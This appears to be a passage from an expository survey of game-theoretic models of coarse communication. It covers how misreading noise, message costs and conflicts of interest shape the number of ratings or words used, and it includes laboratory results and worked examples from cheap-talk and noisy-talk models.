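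No other way of using the line does better than the five ratings. The marks the reader sees can fall anywhere from −12.5 to 112.5, a stretch of 125 points, and each film's mark can appear anywhere within 25 of them. Averaged over that stretch, a mark the reader sees is consistent with 100 × 25/125 = 20 points of quality. A range of m points leaves a loss of at least m²/12, and the reader meets each range with a frequency proportional to its width. The average loss is therefore lowest, at 20²/12, when m is 20 everywhere. To keep m at 20 all the way to the left-hand end, the critic has to mark a fifth of the films at exactly 0 and none between 0 and 25. The same argument then fixes the next rating at 25, and so on along the line.

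This is a fixed channel because the reader's eyesight doesn't depend on which marks the critic uses, though the reader does need to know which marks those are. When the speaker dropped the word "average", two words were better than three only if listeners also stopped hearing it. The critic doesn't need the reader's eyesight to change, and does best to leave nearly all of the line unused despite being free to mark any point on it.

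The result depends on the shape of the noise. If the errors instead follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation, 7.2 points, marking the true quality still loses about 45, but the five ratings, each covering a fifth of the films, now lose about 53. Large errors are rare but possible, so the reader can no longer be sure of correcting them, and mistaking one rating for the next shifts the estimate by 20 points. Misreading therefore doesn't always favour steps over a continuous scale. It did in the original example because the errors had a maximum size and the critic could space the ratings to match.

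### Inflated ratings without a conflict

In the film example, the critic uses all five ratings equally often. Real ratings often bunch at the top, which looks like flattery or fraud. Martel and colleagues find that an optimal distribution of ratings can be inflated or deflated, so a surplus of high ratings doesn't prove that anyone wants to mislead.

An example in *Broad Terms and Organizational Codes* (Sobel, 2016) shows one way this can happen, though nobody in it misreads anything. The state is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the best action is the state plus 0.5, capped at 1. We can think of the state as how ill a patient is, which a nurse reports to a doctor, and the action as the dose the doctor sets, which has a legal maximum. With two words, the best language uses the low word for the bottom third of states and the high word for the rest. The doctor gives every patient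 above 0.5 the maximum dose, so the nurse doesn't need to tell those patients apart. The nurse calls twice as many patients "severe" as "mild". This language serves both nurse and doctor best, though an outsider might suspect the nurse of exaggerating.

Martel and colleagues also propose using their model in reverse, to infer what the sender and receiver are trying to achieve from an observed distribution of ratings, if we believe those ratings come from cooperative behaviour. In the hospital, the surplus of "severe" ratings would suggest that distinctions among the sickest patients make little difference to treatment.

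Such an inference also needs some knowledge of the states. Suppose there is no maximum dose, but severe cases are more common, with a density that rises in proportion to severity. With squared loss, the best boundary between the two words is at 0.62, and the nurse uses the high word for 62% of patients, close to the 67% in Sobel's example. The word frequencies would therefore hardly distinguish the two explanations. The boundary would be more informative, since it lies at 0.33 in Sobel's example and 0.62 here, but we would need an independent measure of how ill the patients were to find it.

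### Words that take effort to learn and decode

A language can also be coarse because words are a burden. Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2006), in *Language and the Theory of the Firm*, model a salesman who describes customers' problems to an engineer. The two can learn at most K words, so they divide the possible problems into K groups and give each group a word. After hearing word k, the engineer still has to work out which of the nₖ problems in the group the customer has. This diagnosis costs d(nₖ), which rises with the number of problems. If pₖ is the probability of word k, the expected cost is

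D = Σ pₖ d(nₖ), summed over the K words.

Suppose there are three problems, one with probability p above 1/3 and the other two equally likely, and diagnosis costs one unit for each problem that the word covers. With two words, the best code uses one for the common problem and the other for both rare problems. The expected cost is p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p. At p = 1/2 this is 1.5, compared with 1.75 if the common problem shared a word with a rare one.

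Crémer and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. In an optimal code, broader words describe less frequent problems. If diagnosis costs rise at least proportionally with breadth, a word broader by two or more problems is also used less often, unless the requirement that each word cover a whole number of problems prevents this.

The vocabulary is small because we assume that people can learn only K words, not because of the decoding cost. Splitting a broad word in two always reduces the cost of diagnosis, so the engineer would like as many words as there are problems. We can derive a finite number of words, instead of assuming one, by adding a cost for each word learned. In the example, a second word reduces the expected cost by 1 + p and a third by 1 − p. If p = 1/2 and each word costs one unit to learn, the second word is worth learning but the third isn't.

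In this theory, misunderstandings arise between people who have learned different codes. Crémer and colleagues give the example of two US Air Force fighters that shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq in April 1994, killing everyone aboard. The Air Force counted helicopters as "aircraft" and the Army pilots did not, a difference that a clearer radio would not have fixed. The Air Force pilots therefore didn't expect any American helicopters in the no-fly zone, and the Army pilots didn't think they were breaching an order by flying there.

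A common code prevents such mistakes but suits each unit less well. Suppose a second team has the same three problems, but a different problem makes up half of its cases. Each team's average cost would be 1.5 with its own two-word code, while the average across both teams would be 1.625 with the best common code.

In Sobel's model, the engineer uses the word to choose an action rather than to search for the exact problem. The loss L(a, θ) depends on the action a and the state θ. The number of words is still fixed in advance, but it now matters which states share a word, not just how many.

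Suppose that 98% of states on a line from 0 to 1 lie within 0.05 of either end. In the model of Crémer and colleagues, with a cost equal to the length that a word covers, using "extreme" for these states and "middling" for the rest has an average cost of 0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.116. Using "low" and "high", divided at the middle, has an average cost of 0.5. But for an engineer who has to act with squared loss, "extreme" is as useless as Bauch's word for everything far from the centre.

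Sobel proves that the best language divides the line into intervals if the loss has the *single-crossing property*. This means that whenever a higher action is better than a lower one in some state, it is also better in every higher state. Squared distance has this property. In several dimensions, a similar condition on the loss makes the cells convex, as in the Voronoi languages of Jäger and colleagues. Crémer and colleagues also consider states on a line, but they have to assume that words cover intervals. Sobel points to colour terms, which nearly always group similar colours, as evidence that real words work this way.

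The rule that broad words are rare no longer holds after the change. The nurse's word "severe" covers two-thirds of the states, and the nurse uses it twice as often as the narrower word. Sobel finds a weaker pattern, in which wider intervals lie where states are less common. This pattern holds when the loss depends only on the distance between action and state and the density of states steadily rises or falls.

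### Telling misreading from cost

We can't tell from the number of ratings in use which explanation is right. Suppose the critic's reader never misreads a mark, but the two players lose 12 points for each rating on the scale. With N ratings, their total loss is 833/N² + 12N, which is lowest at N = 5. The number is also five when ratings lose them no points but the reader can misread a mark by up to 12.5 points.

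The two cases respond differently to changes in the stakes and in legibility. If errors of judgement become eight times as serious and the cost of a rating stays the same, players who face that cost will want ten ratings. Players whose only problem is misreading will still want five, because multiplying every loss by eight does not change which language is best. If instead the largest misreading falls by half, to 6.25 points, the players with the misreading problem should move from five ratings to nine, while those who face a cost have no reason to change.

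A low rate of observed errors is poor evidence that ratings can't be misread. In the film example, the reader always recovers the right one of the five ratings because the critic chose them to be far enough apart to avoid confusion. To detect the noise, an experimenter would have to add ratings in between and see whether readers confuse them. If cost were the only reason for having so few ratings, readers would identify the new ones easily.

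How often people use each message may also help tell the two explanations apart. When messages take effort to send, senders should save those that take the most effort for the states where they matter most, even if every message is equally easy to understand. Effort should make no difference if misreading is the only force. Both forces may be present, though, and noise can make a small effort decisive, as it did for the word "average".

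### Paying for words in the laboratory

In *Costly and discrete communication*, Duffy, Hartwig and Smith (2013) tested whether people use a smaller language when messages cost more. Their experiment follows a model from Hertel and Smith's *Not so cheap talk* (2012), in which the sender has discrete messages that differ in cost.

Forty-eight students at Rutgers University–Camden played in pairs. The sender saw a secret whole number from −3 to 3, and the receiver guessed it in steps of one half. The receiver earned about 100 − 25(a − s)² points, with a minimum of zero, where s was the number and a the guess. The sender earned the same amount minus the cost of the message. An empty message was free, "High" and "Low" cost c each, and the four combinations of two words, such as "High Low", cost 2c. There were therefore as many messages as numbers.

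Each pair played 15 periods at one message cost. The players then changed partners and roles and moved to another cost, until they had played at 10, 30, 50 and 96 points. Sessions followed one of two orders, starting at either the lowest or the highest cost. Duffy and colleagues based most of their analysis on periods 5 to 15, after the players had had time to learn.

In the most informative equilibrium at a cost of 10, each number has its own message. At costs of 30 and 50, senders use only three messages: "Low" for the two lowest numbers, "High" for the two highest, and the empty message for the three in the middle. A separate message for 3 would raise the receiver's payoff from 94 to 100, which is too little to justify the 30-point cost. At a cost of 96, the empty message covers five numbers, and only −3 and 3 have their own messages. At costs above 100, senders should always send the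 empty message.

The difference between the two players' payoffs is what the sender spent, so dividing it by c gives the average number of words per message:

| Cost per word | Words per message, predicted | Words per message, actual | Sender's payoff, predicted | Sender's payoff, actual | Receiver's payoff, predicted | Receiver's payoff, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.43 | 1.39 | 85.7 | 67.1 | 100.0 | 81.0 |
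| 30 | 0.57 | 1.23 | 72.3 | 47.2 | 89.4 | 84.1 |
| 50 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 60.9 | 29.6 | 89.4 | 76.0 |
| 96 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 40.6 | −6.1 | 68.0 | 69.9 |

Senders used fewer words as the cost rose, but they cut back much less than the theory predicts. They kept sending two-word messages at costs where no equilibrium includes any. At a cost of 96 they lost money on average, although they could have guaranteed themselves at least zero by sending only empty messages. Duffy and colleagues call this overcommunication and note that earlier experiments found it in games where the players' interests conflict.

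Cost had a statistically clear effect overall, but not at every increase. Senders sent significantly fewer two-word messages at 50 than at 30, although the equilibrium is the same at both costs, and significantly fewer non-empty messages at 96 than at 50. These measures show that people used expensive messages less often, but not how many different messages each pair still used, so the evidence for a smaller repertoire is indirect.

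The computer delivered every message intact, so this experiment tests cost, not noise. Receivers still misunderstood some messages. At a cost of 10, they earned 81 on average, when understanding every message would have earned them 100. Any one-to-one assignment of the seven messages to the seven numbers is an equilibrium at that cost, so there are 5,040 possible codes, and "High Low" could mean 1, −1 or something else. Receivers earned three points more at a cost of 30 than at 10, though the theory predicts a drop of more than ten points. Perhaps the simpler language that senders moved towards was easier to interpret, which would fit the argument of Martel and colleagues. But the gain is about the size of its standard error, and the experiment wasn't designed to separate this effect from others.

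Roberts and Stevens (2017), in *Information theoretic factors in marking linguistic focus*, varied the noise in a communication game. The players, 120 students in pairs, saw two line figures, each drawn over a grid of 49 cells. The sender had to tell the receiver which figure was the target by clicking on cells in an empty grid. One well-chosen cell was enough to identify the target if it got through. In the noisy conditions, each click on a cell raised the chance that it would get through. Four clicks gave it an 87% chance under low noise and a 34% chance under high noise. In other conditions there was no noise, but a cell took either five or fifteen clicks to send.

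Senders with 30 seconds per turn made about 59 more clicks under high noise than under low noise. As the game went on, those facing high noise also put a smaller share of their clicks on cells common to both figures, which couldn't help the receiver tell the figures apart. Accuracy stayed roughly constant across the conditions. People's response to noise was therefore largely consistent with information theory, since they added redundancy where it was most useful.

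However, each turn offered only two figures to choose between, so senders could not protect their messages by distinguishing fewer things. Roberts and Stevens measured the length, redundancy and accuracy of messages, but not the size of the repertoire. A direct test would make every message free, have the computer corrupt messages at a known rate, and count how many different messages each pair continues to use. Bauch's four-state game would suit this test, because the theory predicts the error rate above which pairs should do better with two strings than with four.

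## When interests conflict: noise that allows more messages

In Hernández and von Stengel's model, the two players can disagree about which states matter most, but neither gains from a wrong guess. An adviser who wants to push a decision in one direction gains from being misunderstood, and errors can then allow more messages instead of favouring a small set.

### An expert who always wants more

Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, describe a company that must choose the capacity of a new product line. Only the regional manager knows the state t, which measures how good local conditions are and is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Headquarters wants a capacity of t, but the manager gains from running a larger division and wants t + b, where b is the manager's *bias*. Each side loses the squared distance between the capacity it wants and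 the capacity headquarters chooses. Messages are free and always arrive intact.

Exact reports can't last, because if headquarters believed them, a manager with b = 0.1 would report 0.6 in state 0.5. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel proved in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that in every equilibrium, the sender in effect reports only which interval the state lies in.

To find the intervals, take a state t on the boundary between two of them. Headquarters responds to each message with the midpoint of its interval. At the boundary, the manager must be indifferent between the two responses, so the capacity the manager wants lies halfway between them:

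t + b = (lower midpoint + upper midpoint) / 2.

If the lower interval has length ℓ and the upper one has length ℓ′, the midpoints are t − ℓ/2 and t + ℓ′/2. Putting these in gives ℓ′ = ℓ + 4b, so each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. With n intervals, the first of length w, the lengths add up to

nw + 2bn(n − 1) = 1.

With n messages, the first interval has a positive length only if the bias b is below 1/(2n(n − 1)). Two messages therefore require a bias below 1/4, three require one below 1/12, and four require one below 1/24. If the bias is above 1/4, only babbling is possible.

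With b = 0.1, the best equilibrium has two messages, "low" for states up to 0.3 and "high" for the rest. Headquarters responds with 0.15 or 0.65. At the boundary the manager wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses. Headquarters would prefer a boundary at 0.5, with responses of 0.25 and 0.75, but then a manager in any state between 0.4 and 0.5 would say "high". With the uneven division, headquarters has an average loss of 0.0308, compared with 0.0833 for babbling. The manager loses the same amount plus b², so before the state is known both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most messages.

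The language is coarse here even without noise, and the finite number of messages is derived rather than assumed. Gordon restates the general theorem that if the sender wants a higher action than the receiver in every state, the number of actions in equilibrium has a finite upper bound. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that partition equilibria exist, and supplied a correct proof. The manager says "high" 70% of the time, slightly more often than the nurse said "severe", so a conflict of interest can inflate ratings too.

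### A pigeon that may not arrive

The idea that an unreliable channel can help goes back to a carrier pigeon example in Roger Myerson's 1991 game theory textbook. The payoffs below are made up for illustration. A scout knows whether the enemy is planning a large or a small attack, each equally likely, and a general decides how many reserves to send. The first number in each cell is the scout's payoff and the second is the general's.

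| Attack | Send all reserves | Send half | Send none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 2, 4 | 0, 3 | −1, 0 |
| Small | 1, 0 | 2, 3 | 0, 4 |

With a reliable messenger, a scout who reported honestly would get no reserves in a small attack. The scout would do better to report a large attack and get all the reserves. The general therefore can't trust the reports and always sends half, which earns the scout 1 on average and the general 3.

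Now suppose the only messenger is a pigeon that gets lost half the time, and the scout releases it only before a large attack. If it arrives, the general sends everything. If it doesn't, the general can't tell whether the attack is small or the pigeon got lost. The chance of a large attack is then one in three, and the general's best choice is still to send half the reserves. This is what the scout wants in a small attack, so the scout has no reason to lie by releasing the pigeon. The scout now earns 1.5 on average and the general 3.25. Noise removes the temptation to exaggerate because silence is weaker evidence of a small attack than an honest report would be, so the general responds to it more mildly.

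### One error in 126

*Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) adds errors to Sobel and Crawford's model. The sender picks a message from a continuum, such as a number between 0 and 1. As with the analysts in Bauch's example, there is a probability ε that a random number replaces the message, whatever the sender sent. The receiver can't tell whether this has happened.

The manager still chooses the message whose response is closest to t + b, but headquarters now hedges by moving its responses towards the pooling action, which is 0.5 here. After a message that signals a poor state, headquarters therefore raises its response, towards the capacity the manager wants.

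Blume and colleagues work out an equilibrium for b = 0.1 and ε = 1/126, in which the manager can use three messages instead of two. The players reserve two numbers as code words, one for states between 0.04 and 0.32 and one for states above 0.32. In states below 0.04, the manager sends any other number at random. Errors almost never produce a reserved number, so headquarters can trust the code words completely and responds to them with the midpoints of their ranges, 0.18 and 0.66.

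Any other number might be an error. The manager sends one deliberately with probability 125/126 × 0.04 = 5/126, and an error produces one with probability 1/126. After an unreserved number, the chance of an error is therefore one in six, and headquarters chooses

5/6 × 0.02 + 1/6 × 0.5 = 0.10.

Both boundaries now satisfy the manager's condition. In state 0.04 the manager wants 0.14, halfway between 0.10 and 0.18, and in state 0.32 the manager wants 0.42, halfway between 0.18 and 0.66. Without noise, headquarters would respond to the lowest message with 0.02. The manager would rather have 0.18 in every state above 0, and so would not send the lowest message in any of those states.

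With noise, headquarters' average loss is 0.0300, compared with 0.0308 in the best equilibrium without it. Blume and colleagues split the change into three parts. Finer intervals alone would cut the loss to 0.0280. Losing the information in one message out of 126 then raises it to 0.0285. Not knowing which messages are errors raises it further to 0.0300, because headquarters now responds to the lowest states with too much capacity. The manager gains as much as headquarters does.

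The same thing would happen if errors deleted messages instead of scrambling them. The manager would say nothing in the lowest states, and whenever headquarters heard nothing, it would have to consider that a message might have been lost, as the general did.

### How many words a message can have

Without noise, it makes no difference whether "low" has one form or a thousand. With noise it does, because a random error is more likely to land on a word with many forms, so headquarters trusts that word less. Blume and colleagues call the division of the message space among the intervals *coding*, and show that different shares lead to different outcomes. For two words, b = 0.1 and an error rate of 10%, their equilibrium conditions give:

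| Share of messages that mean "low" | Boundary between "low" and "high" | Headquarters' loss |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.28 | 0.0396 |
| Half | 0.33 | 0.0393 |
| Almost all | 0.37 | 0.0383 |

Blume and colleagues use the term *front-loading* for giving nearly all the messages to the lowest interval, as in the example with three words. Front-loading directs the errors to the word whose meaning they improve from the manager's point of view, and it moves the boundary closer to the middle, where headquarters wants it.

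Enough noise also removes the upper limit on the number of messages. If ε is at least 2b/(1 + √(2b))², which is about 9.5% for b = 0.1, there is an equilibrium with infinitely many intervals. At a 10% error rate, the top interval covers states above 0.42, the next covers 0.16 to 0.42, the third covers 0.06 to 0.16, and each one after that is 38% as long as the one above it. Without noise, each interval would have to be 0.4 shorter than the one above it, so only a few would fit. With noise, headquarters believes that any message below the top interval has a 20% chance of being an error. Near state 0 it therefore chooses about 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which is what the manager wants there. Because the conflict fades towards the bottom of the scale, the intervals can keep shrinking.

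Those intervals are countable. With still more noise, there are equilibria with uncountably many actions, as many as there are points on a line. A sufficient condition is that ε exceeds 2b. In the lowest states, the manager then sends a different message for every state, coded so that headquarters suspects an error just enough to choose the manager's ideal action. In state 0.1, for instance, a 25% suspicion of error leads it to choose 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.2, which is the manager's ideal. Near the top of the scale, suspicion lowers the response and moves it away from what the manager wants, so no equilibrium reveals every state.

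Even when noise allows more messages, the outcome can be worse than it would be without noise. The equilibrium with infinitely many intervals has a loss of about 0.0318, which is well below the 0.0383 of the best two-word language at the same error rate but above the 0.0308 of two words on a perfect channel.

### How much noise helps, and when

A small amount of noise makes both sides better off for almost every bias below 1/2. The exceptions are 1/8, 1/18, 1/32 and so on, the values of the form 1/(2N²) with N above 1. Between 1/4 and 1/2, where no message is credible on a perfect channel, any error rate short of 100% allows a two-message equilibrium that both prefer to babbling. From the formulas of Blume and colleagues, the best error rates for front-loading are:

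| Bias | Messages without noise | Loss without noise | Best error rate | Messages with noise | Loss with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.14% | 4 | 0.0158 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.8% | 3 | 0.0300 |
| 0.125 | 2 | 0.0365 | 0% | 2 | 0.0365 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.0608 | 6.3% | 2 | 0.0533 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.0833 | 13.5% | 2 | 0.0700 |

The gain is 16% of the loss at a bias of 0.3, but less than 1% at 0.05. At a bias of 0.2, noise moves the boundary from 0.1 to 0.2 without adding a message, which makes the two existing messages more informative.

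The losses in the last column all equal b(1 − b)/3, which *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) shows is the lowest loss any *mediator* can achieve. A mediator is a neutral third party who hears the manager in private and then recommends an action to headquarters, possibly at random. A noisy channel is a crude mediator, because it takes in one message and passes on another according to fixed probabilities, so it is surprising that it can match the best one. Headquarters could reduce the loss further only by committing in advance to follow an arbitrator's decision.

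Jain and Roy give the exact gap between ordinary talk with n messages and the best mediator as (2n²b − 1)²/(12n²). The gap is zero when b = 1/(2n²), which is why noise cannot improve on ordinary talk at a bias of 1/8. *Bayesian Elicitation* (2019) reports laboratory evidence from Blume, Lai and Lim that mediation pushed senders towards revealing their type and raised the receivers' payoff.

Too much noise cancels the gain. At a bias of 0.1, front-loading with three messages beats the perfect channel only up to an error rate of about 2.5%. Blume and colleagues don't know what the best equilibrium looks like for an arbitrary error rate. Noise also helps only if the players coordinate on a good language instead of babbling.

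The direction of the errors matters as much as their number. With a bias of 0.2 and two words, if 6.3% of messages go wrong and all of them arrive as "low", headquarters' loss falls from 0.0608 to 0.0533. If they all arrive as "high", the loss rises to 0.0630, because headquarters responds less strongly to "high" and the manager uses the word in even lower states. Above a bias of 1/4, no communication is possible when the errors all arrive as "high".

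Nobody has to set the error rate precisely, however. Blume and colleagues let it vary continuously from message to message and show that the players can choose code words with error rates close to the one they need. But the message received after an error still doesn't depend on the message sent, so their theorems don't cover errors that follow the similarity rule.

The gain from noise disappears when interests coincide. With b = 0 and a perfect channel, the manager can report the exact state and headquarters loses nothing. There is no exaggeration for noise to reduce, so errors can only do harm. Even then, this kind of noise doesn't favour a small set of messages. The manager can give every state its own message, drawn from a set so sparse that errors almost never land in it, and headquarters recognises every error. The only loss is ε/12, which comes from the rounds with errors, when headquarters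 does no better than under babbling.

Uncertainty can also help when it affects what the sender knows instead of what the receiver hears. *Optimal Information Design in Sender-Receiver Cheap Talk Interactions* (Arieli, 2024) shows that making a fully informed sender's information less precise can benefit both players, and that the receiver gains whenever the sender does. In David Austen-Smith's model, the receiver doesn't know whether the sender has any information, so silence may mean ignorance or bad news. This makes communication possible at levels of bias that would otherwise prevent it, as the unreliable pigeon did.

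### Reports tied to a private standard

The standard that a sender reports against can also be noisy. A financial analyst, for example, may have to justify a price target with an in-house valuation model that investors never see. Bertomeu (2026), in *Private Languages*, calls such a standard an *anchor*. The analyst can report any number, but moving further from the anchor leaves the analyst worse off, perhaps because of a guilty conscience or legal risk. The anchor differs from the true state by a random error, so two analysts who know the same thing may find different reports easy to defend.

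Because of these differences, analysts in the same state use a continuous range of reports, with no gaps. In the film example, where critic and reader wanted the same thing, misreading made it best to leave nearly the whole line unused. The continuous range of reports partly reflects an assumption, though, because Bertomeu considers only equilibria in which the receiver's action rises continuously with the report, which rules out a receiver who responds in steps.

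More surprisingly, reports can become more informative as the cost of departing from the anchor falls. Suppose the state and the anchor's error both follow bell curves with variance 1, the analyst wants an action 0.5 above the investor's ideal, and a report at distance x from the anchor costs cx²/2. Bertomeu's formulas then give:

| Cost parameter c | Share of the investor's uncertainty that remains | Weight of the anchor's error in the report | Analyst's average reporting cost |
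|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.11 | 1.08 |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.01 | 12.3 |

When the penalty c for departing from the anchor is small, the report depends mostly on what the analyst wants the investor to do and hardly at all on the anchor's error. The analyst exaggerates a great deal, but the investor can predict the average exaggeration and subtract it, which leaves the investor with near-perfect information. The analyst bears the loss. At c = 0.1, the analyst already loses more by exaggerating than the 0.63 they would lose if there were no communication at all. When c is exactly zero, the investor can no longer recover the information this way, and only Crawford and Sobel's intervals remain.

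Many real reports pair a number with a coarse label, such as a price target with "buy", "hold" or "sell". In Bertomeu's model, the analyst freely chooses the label before seeing the anchor. When the conflict is small, both sides do better with labels alone. The labels are already narrow in that case, and adding a number makes the higher label more tempting near each boundary, so the labels have to become broader to stay credible. When the conflict is larger, the labels are so broad that adding a number can help. In Bertomeu's example with a bias of 0.5 and two labels, both sides prefer the combination to either labels or numbers alone.
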